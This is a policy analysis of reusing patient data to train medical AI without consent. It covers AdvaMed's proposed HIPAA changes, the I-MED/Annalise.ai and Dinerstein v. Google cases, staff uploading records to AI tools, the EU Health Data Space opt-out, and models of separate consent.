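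This amendment goes well beyond the reuse of de-identified data, so the argument that removing patients' identities prevents most of the harm cannot support it. AdvaMed argues for the amendment on the grounds that the work is lower-risk and that hospitals need certainty about which rules apply.

The other amendment would let a Safe Harbor data set keep dates and locations when an AI project needs them, without an expert's involvement. There are good technical reasons to keep dates, such as when a model that predicts how a disease will progress needs the time between two scans. AdvaMed's examples are treatment dates and ZIP codes, but the proposed text would allow every identifier in both categories, including birth dates and street addresses.

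AdvaMed's safeguards would limit the data set to the minimum of these details that a specific AI project needs and allow the recipient to use them only for AI development or training. The data set would still not qualify as de-identified if the hospital had actual knowledge that the data would identify someone. But a data set with full birth dates and street addresses could qualify if a project needed them. By contrast, a limited data set may not contain street addresses, and its recipient must promise not to identify anyone. The proposal is hard to reconcile with AdvaMed's premise, since the case for reuse without consent depends on removing what identifies patients, and these details help identify them. An amendment limited to treatment dates and ZIP codes would meet the need AdvaMed describes with less risk.

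AdvaMed also wants HHS to confirm that "reasonable efforts" are enough when patients ask to see or correct their data in an AI system, or to learn who has received them. It says organisations can struggle to tell where such systems hold data, especially when several systems exchange them. That may well be true, but it is awkward for an industry that wants more freedom to reuse data, because a hospital that cannot find a patient's data in its own systems will also find it hard to show that nobody has misused them.

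### I-MED and Annalise.ai

An Australian case is an example of large-scale reuse without consent by a company that took de-identification seriously. I-MED, the country's largest imaging network, has 250 clinics and performs more than six million procedures a year. It formed a joint venture, Annalise.ai, with the healthcare AI company Harrison.ai to develop software that helps radiologists read scans.

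Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai "less than 30 million" patient studies and a similar number of written reports. A study is one complete imaging session and may contain several images. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent. Most could not have learned of this until September 2024, when the news site Crikey reported it.

The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), began inquiries the next day and published its findings in July 2025. Australian law gives health information extra protection. An organisation needs consent to use it for a new purpose unless an exception applies, for instance if the patient would reasonably expect the new purpose and it is directly related to the original one. I-MED argued that it did not have to notify patients or get their consent, because it had de-identified the data so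 thoroughly that they were no longer personal information. The outcome of the OAIC's inquiries therefore depended on how I-MED had prepared the data.

I-MED first separated the patient data from the underlying database and scanned the records with text-recognition software. It then applied two hashing techniques to names, addresses, telephone numbers, patient numbers and other unique identifiers. Hashing replaces a value with a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The same value normally produces the same string, so a developer can tell that two scans belong to one patient without learning who the patient is.

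I-MED also changed each date to a random one within a set number of years and merged some details into large groups so that unusual patients did not stand out. Finally, it redacted text in and around the images. This matters in radiology because a scanner can print a patient's name onto the image, and deleting the name from a database does not remove it from the image.

The contract also barred Annalise.ai from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai had to store the data securely and tell I-MED if it received personal information by mistake. In "a very small number of instances", de-identification failed and Annalise.ai did receive personal information. It found and reported the errors, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. The OAIC does not say how many errors there were or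 how many patients they affected.

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind closed the inquiries without further action. Under Australian law, information is generally not personal if identifying someone from it would be so impractical that there is almost no chance of it. Kind accepted that I-MED had not removed the risk of identification entirely, but found that it had reduced it to a sufficiently low level and supported this with sound data governance. She regarded the failures as relatively minor.

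The OAIC published the case as an example of good privacy practice, but warned that the report "should not be taken as an endorsement" of I-MED's practices or as assurance that the company complied more broadly. It also left open the possibility of an investigation. I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025), published the same day, quotes the finding and the praise but leaves out the warning.

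The OAIC's inquiries were preliminary and relied partly on samples that I-MED and Annalise.ai supplied. Its staff found no identifiable information in the samples, but the OAIC does not report trying to trace any scan back to a patient. The case is good evidence that careful de-identification can satisfy a regulator, but weaker evidence that nobody could identify these patients.

I-MED's method also differs from what US law requires. Under Safe Harbor, a code left in the data must not derive from information about the patient, so a hashed name would fail. But I-MED did more than a US hospital has to by having a contract with the recipient. HIPAA does not require one for de-identified data, according to a summary of the HHS guidance on Mondaq. A US hospital could hand over 30 million de-identified scans without the vendor promising not to re-identify anyone or pass the scans on. The Australian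 regulator assessed I-MED's contract along with its other practices.

Carter and Prictor criticised I-MED in 2024, before the OAIC had reached its view. They thought the scans were probably still "sensitive information" under the Privacy Act and doubted that patients would reasonably have expected the disclosure. The OAIC later disagreed on the first point, so it did not have to decide what patients expected.

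Carter and Prictor's criticism of how I-MED treated its patients does not depend on that legal question. I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", but they note that only 20% of Australians read and understand privacy policies. Angry patients were reportedly avoiding I-MED's clinics. There was no sign that anyone had identified these patients from the training data, so they were probably angry that they had not been asked, or about who stood to profit. If some of them put off a scan they needed, the secrecy harmed them in a way that de-identification could not prevent.

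Carter and Prictor do not conclude that I-MED should have written to millions of people. They describe an alternative called "consent to governance", in which communities help design the system that approves uses of health data. Individuals then decide whether to allow all future uses it approves. This resembles the broad consent that AdvaMed proposes, but gives patients a part in setting the rules.

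### Dinerstein v. Google

The best-known US lawsuit over this kind of sharing ended without a ruling on whether the sharing was lawful. In 2017 the University of Chicago and Google announced a project to predict patients' future medical events with machine learning. The university gave Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. It described the records as de-identified, but they contained treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes. Under US law they were a limited data set, as a lawyer points out in Holland & Knight's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and How to Comply with HIPAA* (2023).

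Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the university's hospital twice in June 2015, sued on behalf of all the patients. He had carried a smartphone with Google apps, which he said had sent Google his location. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching the times when their phones were in particular hospital departments with the dates in the records. He did not allege that Google had done so, and its agreement with the university prohibited it from identifying anyone.

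Dinerstein had signed an admission form that allowed the hospital to share his information for approved research, including research with commercial value. But the hospital had also promised in its privacy notice to get written permission before selling patients' information. Google paid no money for the records, but in return the university received a perpetual licence to use the resulting models and predictions for its own non-commercial research.

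In 2020 the district court found that the sharing appeared to satisfy both of HIPAA's research routes. But it found it plausible that the licence counted as payment, which would make the exchange a sale without authorisation and a breach of the hospital's promise. This finding matters for AI vendors in particular, because a hospital that supplies training data may well want free or cheap use of the product in return. The court still dismissed the contract claim because Dinerstein had not shown any financial loss.

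The appeal court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 on a different ground: Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of concrete injury a federal court requires to hear a case. According to the summary in Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*, the court considered the risk of re-identification too speculative and held that a broken promise without further harm was not enough. Dinerstein also could not rely on what the university had gained, because he had to show a loss of his own.

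The appeal court did not decide whether the university had violated HIPAA or sold the records. In *Report on Patient Privacy* (2023), a newsletter for compliance staff, Shannon Hartsfield of the law firm Holland & Knight warned hospitals not to treat the case as a precedent for using limited data sets in AI, because HHS and the Federal Trade Commission can still investigate. Her colleague Beth Pitman thought the case showed the importance of explaining to patients what their information may be used for.

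The firm also changed its own model privacy notice, partly because of the district court's opinion. Under the new wording, the hospital now promises to obtain written permission for a sale "except if HIPAA permits it". This is sensible legal advice, but it gives the hospital more freedom while patients learn little about what the hospital intends to do.

The ruling leaves patients with little recourse of their own. HIPAA does not let individuals sue over a violation, and after *Dinerstein* a state-law claim is unlikely to succeed in the same federal courts unless the plaintiff can show actual harm, such as re-identification. A patient whose records are on a company's servers has almost no way to find out whether they have been re-identified. Enforcement depends mostly on regulators, as it does in England, where a class action over the Royal Free's records failed.

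### When staff skip de-identification

De-identification protects patients only if someone carries it out, and several US institutions disclosed failures in 2026. Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and care provider in New York, published a notice about its radiology AI research on 5 November. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that unnamed individuals had entered patients' information into AI tools for processing with machine learning, without the patients' permission and against Weill Cornell's privacy policies. The institution had found out on 6 September.

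The information included medical record numbers, the accession numbers that hospitals use to track images, dates and times of service, and clinical details such as diagnoses and treatment plans, but no names, addresses, telephone numbers or Social Security numbers. Record numbers and full dates are both on the Safe Harbor list, so removing the names had not de-identified the data, though someone could easily think of such a file as anonymous.

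Weill Cornell said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. Stempniak does not report how many patients were involved, which tools the individuals used or whether an ethics committee had approved the project.

Ethics approval does not necessarily prevent accidental disclosure of patient data. Loma Linda University Health (2026), a Californian hospital group, reported that on 25 May a file from an approved study ended up on an external AI platform by mistake. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care. Outside research, Diaz (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an AI tool it had not approved.

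Defenders of reuse can fairly reply that these people broke the rules, and that a stricter consent requirement would not have stopped someone already ignoring a privacy policy. But the incidents are evidence against assuming that data used for AI research have been through a process like I-MED's. They also bear on AdvaMed's separate request for HHS to confirm that hospitals may put identifiable data through an outside company's generative AI tool for treatment, payment or operations. AdvaMed would attach conditions, such as requiring that the tool retain nothing. Each staff member would then have to know which tools met those conditions and whether a task counted as operations or research.

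## The view that a public body should license reuse and patients may opt out

I-MED and Annalise.ai decided between themselves what to do with patients' scans, as the University of Chicago and Google did with patients' records. A public body could instead decide who may reuse the data and for what purpose. Nobody would ask each patient for consent, but any patient could opt out. Defenders argue that patients owe something to future patients. The closest law is the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation that will open data from medical devices to outside researchers and companies from March 2029.

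### What patients may owe one another

Someone with a heart monitor relies on models that vendors trained on other people's recordings. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian argue in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* (2016) that patients should help others in a similar way. They start from the duty of easy rescue, which holds that people should help others when they can do so at little or no risk to themselves. The standard example is a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond by getting their clothes wet. On this argument, a patient whose records go into a low-risk study gives up about as little, and the study may save lives. They conclude that only studies with more than minimal risk should need consent.

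In *Consent and the ethical duty to participate in health data research* (2018), Angela Ballantyne and Owen Schaefer explain what this means for research ethics committees. Committees usually ask whether it would be practical to obtain consent. Ballantyne and Schaefer think that for some studies they should instead assess the public good of the research, how far it has involved the public and how open it is. The change would matter most for devices with an app, because an app makes it easy to ask patients for consent.

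David Larson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI in *Ethics of using and sharing clinical imaging data for artificial intelligence* (2020). They argue that once a scan has been used for the patient's care, its main purpose is fulfilled and it should become a kind of public good for future patients. In their view, nobody owns it, and everyone who holds it is a steward with duties to the patient and the public. They would waive consent only where asking for it is prohibitively costly or burdensome. They also think it unethical for hospitals to charge more for access than it costs them to provide, whether in money or in kind. By that standard, the University of Chicago's free licence to use Google's models looks ethically doubtful.

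The duty to contribute data depends on benefit to other patients, unlike AdvaMed's case for reuse, which depends on removing patients' identities. The duty therefore does not support a use that helps nobody, however well the data are de-identified. Someone has to judge the benefit, and a vendor is poorly placed to judge its own project, which is probably the best reason for involving a public body.

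### Ploug's reply

In *In defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020), Thomas Ploug rejects this argument because easy rescue does not create a "perfect" duty to take part in the research, meaning one that leaves the person no choice about when to act. It may create a looser duty, like the duty to give to charity, which people can meet in other ways. Ploug also disputes that the harm to patients is always small. Possible harms include breaches of privacy, lower trust, worse treatment, stigma, unequal access to care and control by third parties. Some of these are hard to measure, but the patients who reportedly avoided I-MED's clinics are an example of lost trust.

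Ploug also rejects the argument that consent is unnecessary because serious harm from research on records is rare. There are good reasons to doubt it. Patients can seldom find out what a company has done with their records, so a short list of known harms is weak evidence of safety. A person can also wrong a stranger without harming them, for example by reading their diary and putting it back.

The pond example shows that the passer-by should help, not that someone else may take what is needed from the passer-by without asking. States do enforce some modest contributions, such as taxes and the reporting of infectious diseases, but through public laws and for public purposes. The duty to contribute therefore gives more support to a system that a legislature has approved than to a private contract between a hospital and a vendor.

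An opt-out meets part of Ploug's objection because it leaves patients free to refuse, though that freedom does little for patients who have never heard of it. It also shows that the EU does not treat the duty as strict, since there would be no reason to let patients out of a strict duty. The regulation's preamble presents the opt-out as a balance between researchers' need for representative data and people's autonomy, according to a guideline that Hungarian, Belgian and other officials and experts wrote for the bodies that will run the system (Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*). They add that the opt-out is not presumed consent. The law permits the reuse, and a patient's silence does not count as agreement.

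### What the GDPR already allows without consent

The GDPR allows some uses of health data without consent. A controller needs a legal basis under Article 6, as for any personal data, and an exception under Article 9, which otherwise forbids the use of health data. Explicit consent is one exception. Others cover medical care, scientific research, substantial public interest and public health, including the quality and safety of medical devices. The exceptions for research and public health depend on EU or national law with suitable safeguards, and countries may add their own conditions. Ireland, for example, requires explicit consent for health research unless a committee waives the requirement.

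The GDPR also limits changes of purpose. Unless it has consent or a specific law to rely on, a controller may use data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider:

- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data
- how sensitive the data are
- what the new use could mean for the person
- which safeguards apply, such as pseudonymisation

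Under the GDPR, scientific research counts as compatible with the purpose for which the data were first collected if the controller follows the regulation's safeguards for research. A hospital can therefore often study its old scans without asking the patients again, though it still needs an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data.

A vendor's position depends largely on whether training a commercial model counts as scientific research. The GDPR's preamble describes research broadly, including privately funded research and technological development, but its articles do not define it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a definition that would allow research to also have a commercial aim. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that this would be the first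 definition of research in the operative part of any EU law and could become a reference point for others.

In its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* (27 November 2026), Science Europe welcomes the idea of a definition but wants it to depend on the nature and methods of the work rather than its expected contribution to innovation. It also asks for transparency and scientific independence. A vendor that improved its own model and published nothing would probably find that definition harder to meet.

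These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They rejected a proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have taken some pseudonymised data outside the GDPR, and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

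### Which data the EHDS opens, and to whom

Under the GDPR, a hospital may share data for research but usually does not have to. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the EHDS, makes sharing compulsory once a public authority called a health data access body approves a request. Article 51 lists the data that holders must make available, including personal health data that medical devices generate automatically, other health data from devices, and electronic health records. These categories should cover both heart monitor recordings and hospital scans.

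Under the definition reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025), data holders include companies that develop health products as well as hospitals. For personal data, the holder must be a controller. The clinic is the controller for recordings from Abbott's implant, so the access body would normally request them from the clinic even though they are on Abbott's server. Abbott could be a holder for its own research data. Very small businesses are exempt unless national law includes them, so some small cardiology practices may not have to take part.

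A vendor can't refuse to share data simply because they contain trade secrets. It can tell the access body which parts need protection, and the body can impose conditions such as a contract with the recipient. The body must refuse access only if it can't otherwise deal with a serious risk to the vendor's rights. A company might therefore gain access to some of a competitor's recordings, which few hospitals or vendors would offer.

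Article 53 lists the permitted purposes. Some, such as official statistics and monitoring threats to public health, are only for public bodies. Companies can apply to do scientific research, which expressly covers "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including those in medical devices. The research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high quality and safety in care, medicines or devices, and it must aim to benefit users such as patients and health professionals. A company that wanted to build a more accurate heart monitor would probably qualify, even if it planned to sell the monitor at a profit.

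Access bodies may charge fees in proportion to their costs, and the fees may also cover the data holder's costs. Larson and colleagues propose a similar limit for hospitals. The limit applies only to the price of the data, so a company may charge any price for the product it develops from them. Patients who contributed their recordings get no right to use that product.

### Banned uses and their limits

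Article 54 bans using data obtained through the EHDS to make decisions that harm a person or group, if those decisions have legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects. The ban explicitly covers decisions about job offers, exclusion from insurance or credit, and changes to premiums or loan conditions. The article also bans using the data for advertising or marketing, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or products designed to be addictive.

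A company that uses the data for a banned purpose, takes personal data out of the secure system or tries to identify patients can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An access body can also revoke the company's permission and exclude it from the EHDS for up to five years.

Because the ban covers groups, an insurer could not use EHDS data to raise premiums for everyone with a particular heart rhythm. But recipients must publish their results in anonymous form, and it is less clear that the ban would stop an insurer from using a published study to change its prices. The ban also does not apply to heart data that an insurer obtains elsewhere, such as from a claim.

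Article 1(8) of the EHDS does not affect private agreements on access to health data. A European hospital could still give scans to a vendor under a contract like I-MED's, subject to the GDPR and national law, without approval from an access body. The EHDS opt-out would not apply. A vendor with good hospital contracts may well prefer this route, so the EHDS may matter more to newcomers and university researchers than to large companies.

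### One application for heart-monitor data

Suppose a company wants to train a model to recognise pauses in the heartbeat and needs recordings from 20,000 patients at clinics in one EU country. It applies to that country's access body. In its application, the company must explain what it wants to do, which data it needs, what benefit it expects, how it will protect the data, and who will have access and for how long. If it needed data from several countries, it could submit one application, but each country would decide on access to its own data.

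The access body provides anonymised data if that is enough for the project. If the company needs pseudonymised data, it must explain why, for example because it has to follow each patient's heart rhythm over several years. It must also show that it has a legal basis under the GDPR. Only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the information that links pseudonymised data back to patients.

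The access body then applies the test in Article 68. The project must have a permitted purpose, and the data must be necessary and proportionate. The company needs suitable expertise and safeguards, and must pass an ethics assessment if national law requires one. The body also considers risks to security and public order. If the application meets the requirements and deals with those risks, the body must grant a permit.

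This is narrower than the review Ballantyne and Schaefer have in mind. The company has to explain the expected benefit, but the body does not have to decide whether that benefit is large enough to justify using patients' data without consent. A model slightly better than those on sale could meet the test, and so could one that would save many lives. Much will depend on how strictly access bodies interpret "proportionate".

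If the body grants the permit, it requests the recordings from the clinics and prepares them for the company. The regulation limits how long each step may take.

| Step | Normal limit | Limit with an extension |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| The clinics supply the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body makes the data available | 2 months | Longer if the body specifies it |
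| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

The company works on the recordings in a secure processing environment and does not receive a copy. This is a controlled computer system that only the people named in the permit can enter, and it logs what they do. Before the company downloads anything, the access body must check that the download contains no personal data.

This check may prove difficult for AI, because the company wants to take away a trained model, and Article 73 does not mention models. The EU's data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since it may sometimes be possible to extract personal data from it. Access bodies will therefore need a way to test models before release, and a model that fails would have to stay inside the system.

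A permit can last up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The body must delete the data from the secure environment within six months of the permit's expiry. If the company completed its application on 1 May 2029 and each step took the normal maximum time, it would have a permit by 1 August 2029 and the data by 1 January 2030. If the permit ran from its date of issue and received the full extension, the company could use the data until August 2049, and the body would have to delete them by February 2050.

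The access body must publish the application soon after receiving it, and its decision within 30 working days of making it. Its public register must show who received access to which data sets, for what purpose and with what results. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing its work, unless the access body allows more time. Unlike I-MED's patients, patients under the EHDS could look up the company and its project. But nobody has to notify them individually, and the register doesn't show whether a particular person's recordings were included.

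### What the opt-out does

Article 71 lets anyone opt out of secondary use under the EHDS at any time, without giving a reason, and change their mind later. Every EU country must provide a simple way to do this. The choice does not affect the patient's care.

The opt-out applies only to permits granted after the patient registers it. If a patient with a heart monitor opts out the day after the company receives its permit, the company can use that patient's recordings until the permit expires. Misek and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that removing people from a data set during a study would make the analysis impossible to check. That argument is reasonable for a two-year study but harder to accept for a permit that may run for twenty years, since the EHDS does not require the company to check whether patients still agree.

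A patient who reverses an opt-out should also know that future projects can then use data recorded while the opt-out was in force.

The opt-out works only if someone can identify the patient in the data set. A holder that no longer needs to know who its data are about does not have to collect more information just to apply an opt-out. Abbott could probably use the implant's serial number to find a patient who had opted out, but a hospital that had permanently removed every link to its patients could not. The opt-out still prevents an access body from anonymising a patient's data for a new EHDS project, because anonymisation itself uses personal data.

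Countries may also pass laws that override the opt-out in some cases, making it compulsory for patients to contribute their data. The applicant must be a public body with public health tasks, or an organisation that performs such tasks or works on a public authority's behalf. The purpose must be public health, policymaking, official statistics or research for important reasons of public interest, and there must be no other timely and effective way to get the data. A device company could not use this exception for its own product development, but it might qualify if a health ministry commissioned the work.

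### Why the opt-out may be hard to run

The EHDS leaves each country to design its own opt-out, and a patient's choice in one country does not carry over to others. A patient who lives in Belgium but had a monitor implanted in Germany may have to opt out in both. Misek and colleagues recommend telling patients this, but say their guideline cannot resolve the problem.

Countries can also decide how detailed the choice should be. They could offer a single opt-out from everything, or let patients exclude genetic data, a particular hospital or a type of purpose. A choice by purpose would suit someone willing to share data with a university but not a company, if the country defined its options that way. Too many options could confuse patients and make the system harder to run. They can also increase the risk of identification, because each extra filter reveals something about the people it removes.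 The guideline recommends a small number of meaningful options.

Someone has to keep a record of who has opted out, and that record may be sensitive. A person's choice to exclude only certain data could suggest that those data contain something they want to hide. The guideline recommends encryption, strict limits on access and a log of every change. An opt-out takes effect when the system records it, so a patient's paper form could come too late to apply to a permit that the body grants while the form is waiting to be processed.

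Patients may also confuse the EHDS opt-out with other rights. The GDPR gives people a right to object to some uses of their personal data, but they must normally give reasons related to their own situation, and a controller can sometimes override the objection. Using one right does not trigger the other. An EHDS opt-out also does not remove a patient from a national cancer registry or from research under a private contract. Someone who tells a clinic "I don't want my data used for research" may therefore need to make several requests. The guideline suggests that countries explain how staff should interpret such a general statement.

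The guideline is not entirely consistent about how to present the choice. It says information should be neutral and should not suggest that opting out is undesirable. It also says secondary use should become "the norm rather than the exception" and encourages access bodies to show its benefits so that people do not opt out through misunderstanding. It warns that many refusals could make the data less representative. The bodies that explain the opt-out may therefore also need people not to use it, so there is a case for asking patient organisations to write or check the information.

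### When the system starts

The start date for reuse depends on the type of data.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Countries must have told the Commission which access bodies they have chosen. The Commission must have set application templates and requirements for secure environments. |
| 26 March 2029 | Reuse begins for most data, including device data, electronic health records, insurance claims and data from wellness apps. |
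| 26 March 2031 | Reuse begins for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials and device studies, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. |
| 26 March 2033 | The Commission must have evaluated the EHDS, including the opt-out and its effects on research and fundamental rights. |

Recordings from routine use of a heart monitor fall under the 2029 date, but those from a formal clinical study of the same monitor may not become available until 2031.

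Countries start from very different positions. Finland has had a permit authority for health data, Findata, since 2020, and France its Health Data Hub since 2019. Germany passed a law on the use of health data in 2024. Others have less to build on, and the guideline allows for large differences in how far countries have digitised their health systems. Some of the shared technical rules are also unfinished. The Commission has asked for comments on draft requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*.

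Misek and colleagues suggest that countries could open the opt-out before access bodies accept their first applications, for example a month earlier. Patients would have somewhat longer than that, because an opt-out applies to a project if the system records it before the body grants the project's permit. Anyone who first hears of the EHDS after permits have been granted can keep their data out of later projects but not those already approved.

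## The view that reuse for AI needs separate consent

Some hold that a vendor should be allowed to train a model on a patient's recordings only if the patient has agreed to that use when asked about it separately from treatment. Under the EHDS, by contrast, data can go to outside researchers and companies unless the patient opts out. The laws that come closest to requiring separate consent are in US states, though most of them exempt data held by hospitals and clinics.

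### Why agreeing to treatment may not be enough

*Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) argues that regulators, insurers and health systems should require separate opt-in consent before a company trains AI on patients' data. Companies that offer mental health care online increasingly train AI on transcripts of therapy sessions. Lyra Health, for example, reportedly used de-identified transcripts to develop a chatbot for employers and health systems. The consent form would explain in plain language which data the company will use or derive, what it will develop and what commercial arrangements are involved.

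The simplest argument for separate consent is that a patient who agrees to treatment has not agreed to help build a product. Therapists already need separate consent to record a session for training or assessing other therapists, which they usually do less than once a year. The consent form covers only that purpose, and the patient can revoke consent. An online platform, however, can record every session and train a model on all of them under its terms of service. A defender of reuse could reply that a trainee hears the patient's voice, while a developer may see only de-identified text. That explains part of the difference in consent requirements, but the platform also collects far more data from each patient.

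Larrauri and colleagues also argue that nobody can foresee what a company will later do with the data. They compare patients' data to the cells that researchers took from Henrietta Lacks without her consent in 1951, which laboratories could then reproduce indefinitely. A company can do more with data than with cells, because it can combine data from different sources and draw new inferences. This argument also raises a problem for consent, since patients can't make an informed choice about uses that even the company has not thought of. It supports asking patients again when the purpose changes more strongly than it supports asking them to consent once at the start.

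Inferences can also harm people the data don't name. An employer or insurer could use profiles built from therapy data to spot people with costly or disabling conditions. *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* (Amer, Gittins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from opioid addiction, in which police could use an analysis of where people need help to decide where to patrol.

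The danger is real, but individual consent does little to prevent it. If enough other people agree, a company can still train the model and apply it to someone who refused. Limits on use, such as the EHDS ban on using its data to exclude people from insurance, address the danger more directly.

### What "I agree" means

Larrauri and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an organisation can get permission to use data:

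- In clinical research, participants give informed consent, which requires disclosure, voluntary choice and comprehension.
- For secondary use, the law may authorise reuse without individual consent, for example after de-identification or an ethics committee's waiver in the United States, or on other legal grounds in Europe.
- In contractual assent, users click "I agree" on terms of service that few of them read or understand.

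They consider contractual assent the weakest of these and say mental health platforms largely rely on it. They also concede that a research consent form proves only that someone disclosed the information, not that the participant understood it.

In the app for Abbott's heart monitor, tapping "Accept" counts as consent in some countries and only as acknowledgement in others, and patients may not know which they have given. A separate question about product development would at least make clear what they were agreeing to.

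Terms of service also give patients little choice. Larrauri and colleagues describe the options as "a blank check or refusal". Employees who get therapy through an employer's contract with Lyra must accept the terms or go without that care. A patient who needs a heart monitor because of repeated fainting is in much the same position, and a clearer form would not make that patient's agreement more voluntary.

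The usual reply is that patients should be able to refuse without losing any care. The monitor would send its recordings and the clinic would receive its alerts whether or not the patient agreed to the data being used for product development. Amer and colleagues likewise want addiction services to ensure that people who decline to share data are not disadvantaged. But this works only for uses that aren't necessary to provide the device. Patients can't opt out of safety monitoring that the law requires, and a vendor could stretch that category to cover other uses. Abbott already lists developing new features among the uses it bases on its legal duties.

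Refusal can still harm the group. People who use drugs often have good reason to distrust institutions, and if many of them decline, their needs disappear from the data. Amer and colleagues call this "data absenteeism". A model trained on everyone else may then work worse for them, and protecting each person who refuses does not prevent that. Involving patients earlier may help. In British Columbia, people with opioid addiction help choose the questions that researchers study with a large data set on overdoses.

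### From therapy to scans and heart signals

Larrauri and colleagues base their argument on the distinctive features of mental health data. Patients often produce these data in distress, and the conditions carry a heavy stigma. They accept that similar practices in other sectors "remain subject to debate" and contrast therapy transcripts with routine clinical care. Their paper therefore does not argue that reusing every X-ray requires separate consent.

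Part of the argument for separate consent to reuse therapy transcripts also applies to medical scans. Treatment is not product development, whether or not the data carry stigma, and this is equally true of a chest X-ray. Distress is not unique to therapy either. But a transcript contains what a patient confided, often about other people as well, while a de-identified X-ray of a broken wrist contains nothing comparable. The case for requiring separate consent for scans therefore has to rest mainly on the patient's right to decide, and it must overcome the practical difficulty of asking people whom a hospital scanned years ago.

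Heart signals fall somewhere in between. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, points out that a momentary rise in heart rate and breathing can reveal stress or arousal. Combined with perspiration and speech, these signs may reveal more about a person's emotions than measurements of the nervous system do. Years of continuous heart data could therefore expose much of a person's private life. Abbott's implant records suspicious episodes and general trends, which probably reveal less.

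The argument best fits AI tools that record consultations, because they capture the same kind of talk as a therapy session. Gupta and Braga discuss such tools in *Cross-border data flows and privacy risks in AI-enabled medical devices* and conclude that "opt-outs are insufficient". They want vendors to find any data that lack valid consent and exclude those data from training. They present this largely as existing law, which overstates what the law requires, given HIPAA's treatment of de-identified data and the GDPR's exceptions for research.

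The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, would require consent for every kind of patient data. It submitted *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) to the US health department on 23 February, the same month AdvaMed asked the department for freer reuse. EPIC would allow training on a patient's de-identified data only with "separate and explicit consent" outside the standard admission forms. Under that rule, the University of Chicago could not have relied on the form Matt Dinerstein signed when he entered hospital.

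EPIC's reasons are mostly about security. It warns that outsiders can re-identify people by combining data sets, and that the huge data sets AI needs attract hackers. These are better reasons for strong security and for using less data, both of which EPIC also recommends, than for requiring consent, because agreeing to a use doesn't make a patient harder to identify. Consent would let patients decide whether to take the risk, but only if someone gave them an honest estimate of it.

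### Four ways to ask a heart-monitor patient

Separate consent can take several forms, which differ mainly in how much the patient knows when answering and how often the question comes back.

With specific consent, the patient agrees to one project at a time. The vendor can describe the model it wants to build and name its partners. But it has to ask patients again for each new project, and it can't use data from those who don't answer.

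Broad consent takes only one request, but critics doubt that patients can make an informed choice before there is a project to describe. Ploug and Holm (2017) reply in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* that general information about future research will satisfy many people. That may be true of university research into heart disease, but a broad consent to "AI development" would tell patients little more than the terms of service do. It also would not meet Larrauri and colleagues' demand that the form state what the company will develop.

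Dynamic consent lets patients change their choices over time. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a personalised digital interface for two-way communication between researchers and participants. According to *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, a patient might allow some kinds of research in advance, ask to be messaged about others, or pause participation and resume later. The software attaches these choices to the patient's data, so that further sharing stops if the patient changes their mind. The interface can also show who has received the data and what they found.

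*Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data* presents dynamic consent as a more accessible way to opt out. Anyone who believes that training requires consent would want sharing to be off by default, so that data from patients who never open the consent interface is not used. A patient who turns sharing on and later turns it off may be too late to keep their data out of a model that the vendor has already trained.

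Meta consent lets patients choose how they want to be asked for consent. In Ploug and Holm's version, the patient picks one of four answers for each listed type of data and research: never allow, always ask, ask rarely or always allow. "Ask rarely" means broad consent to a category, and "always allow" means blanket consent to all research of that type. Before confirming, the patient sees an estimate of how many requests these choices will bring and how far they will limit research. Patients can change their answers at any time, and the system regularly reminds them to review them.

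The table assumes a vendor that starts four projects a year, all commercial, and an implant that lasts six years.

| Design | What the patient would see | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | A message in the app about one project, with a "yes" and a "no" button | 24 times |
| Broad consent | A question about a category, such as "research to improve heart devices" | Once, at registration |
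| Dynamic consent | A page of switches, a list of recipients and news of results | At registration, then whenever the patient opens the page or has asked for a message |
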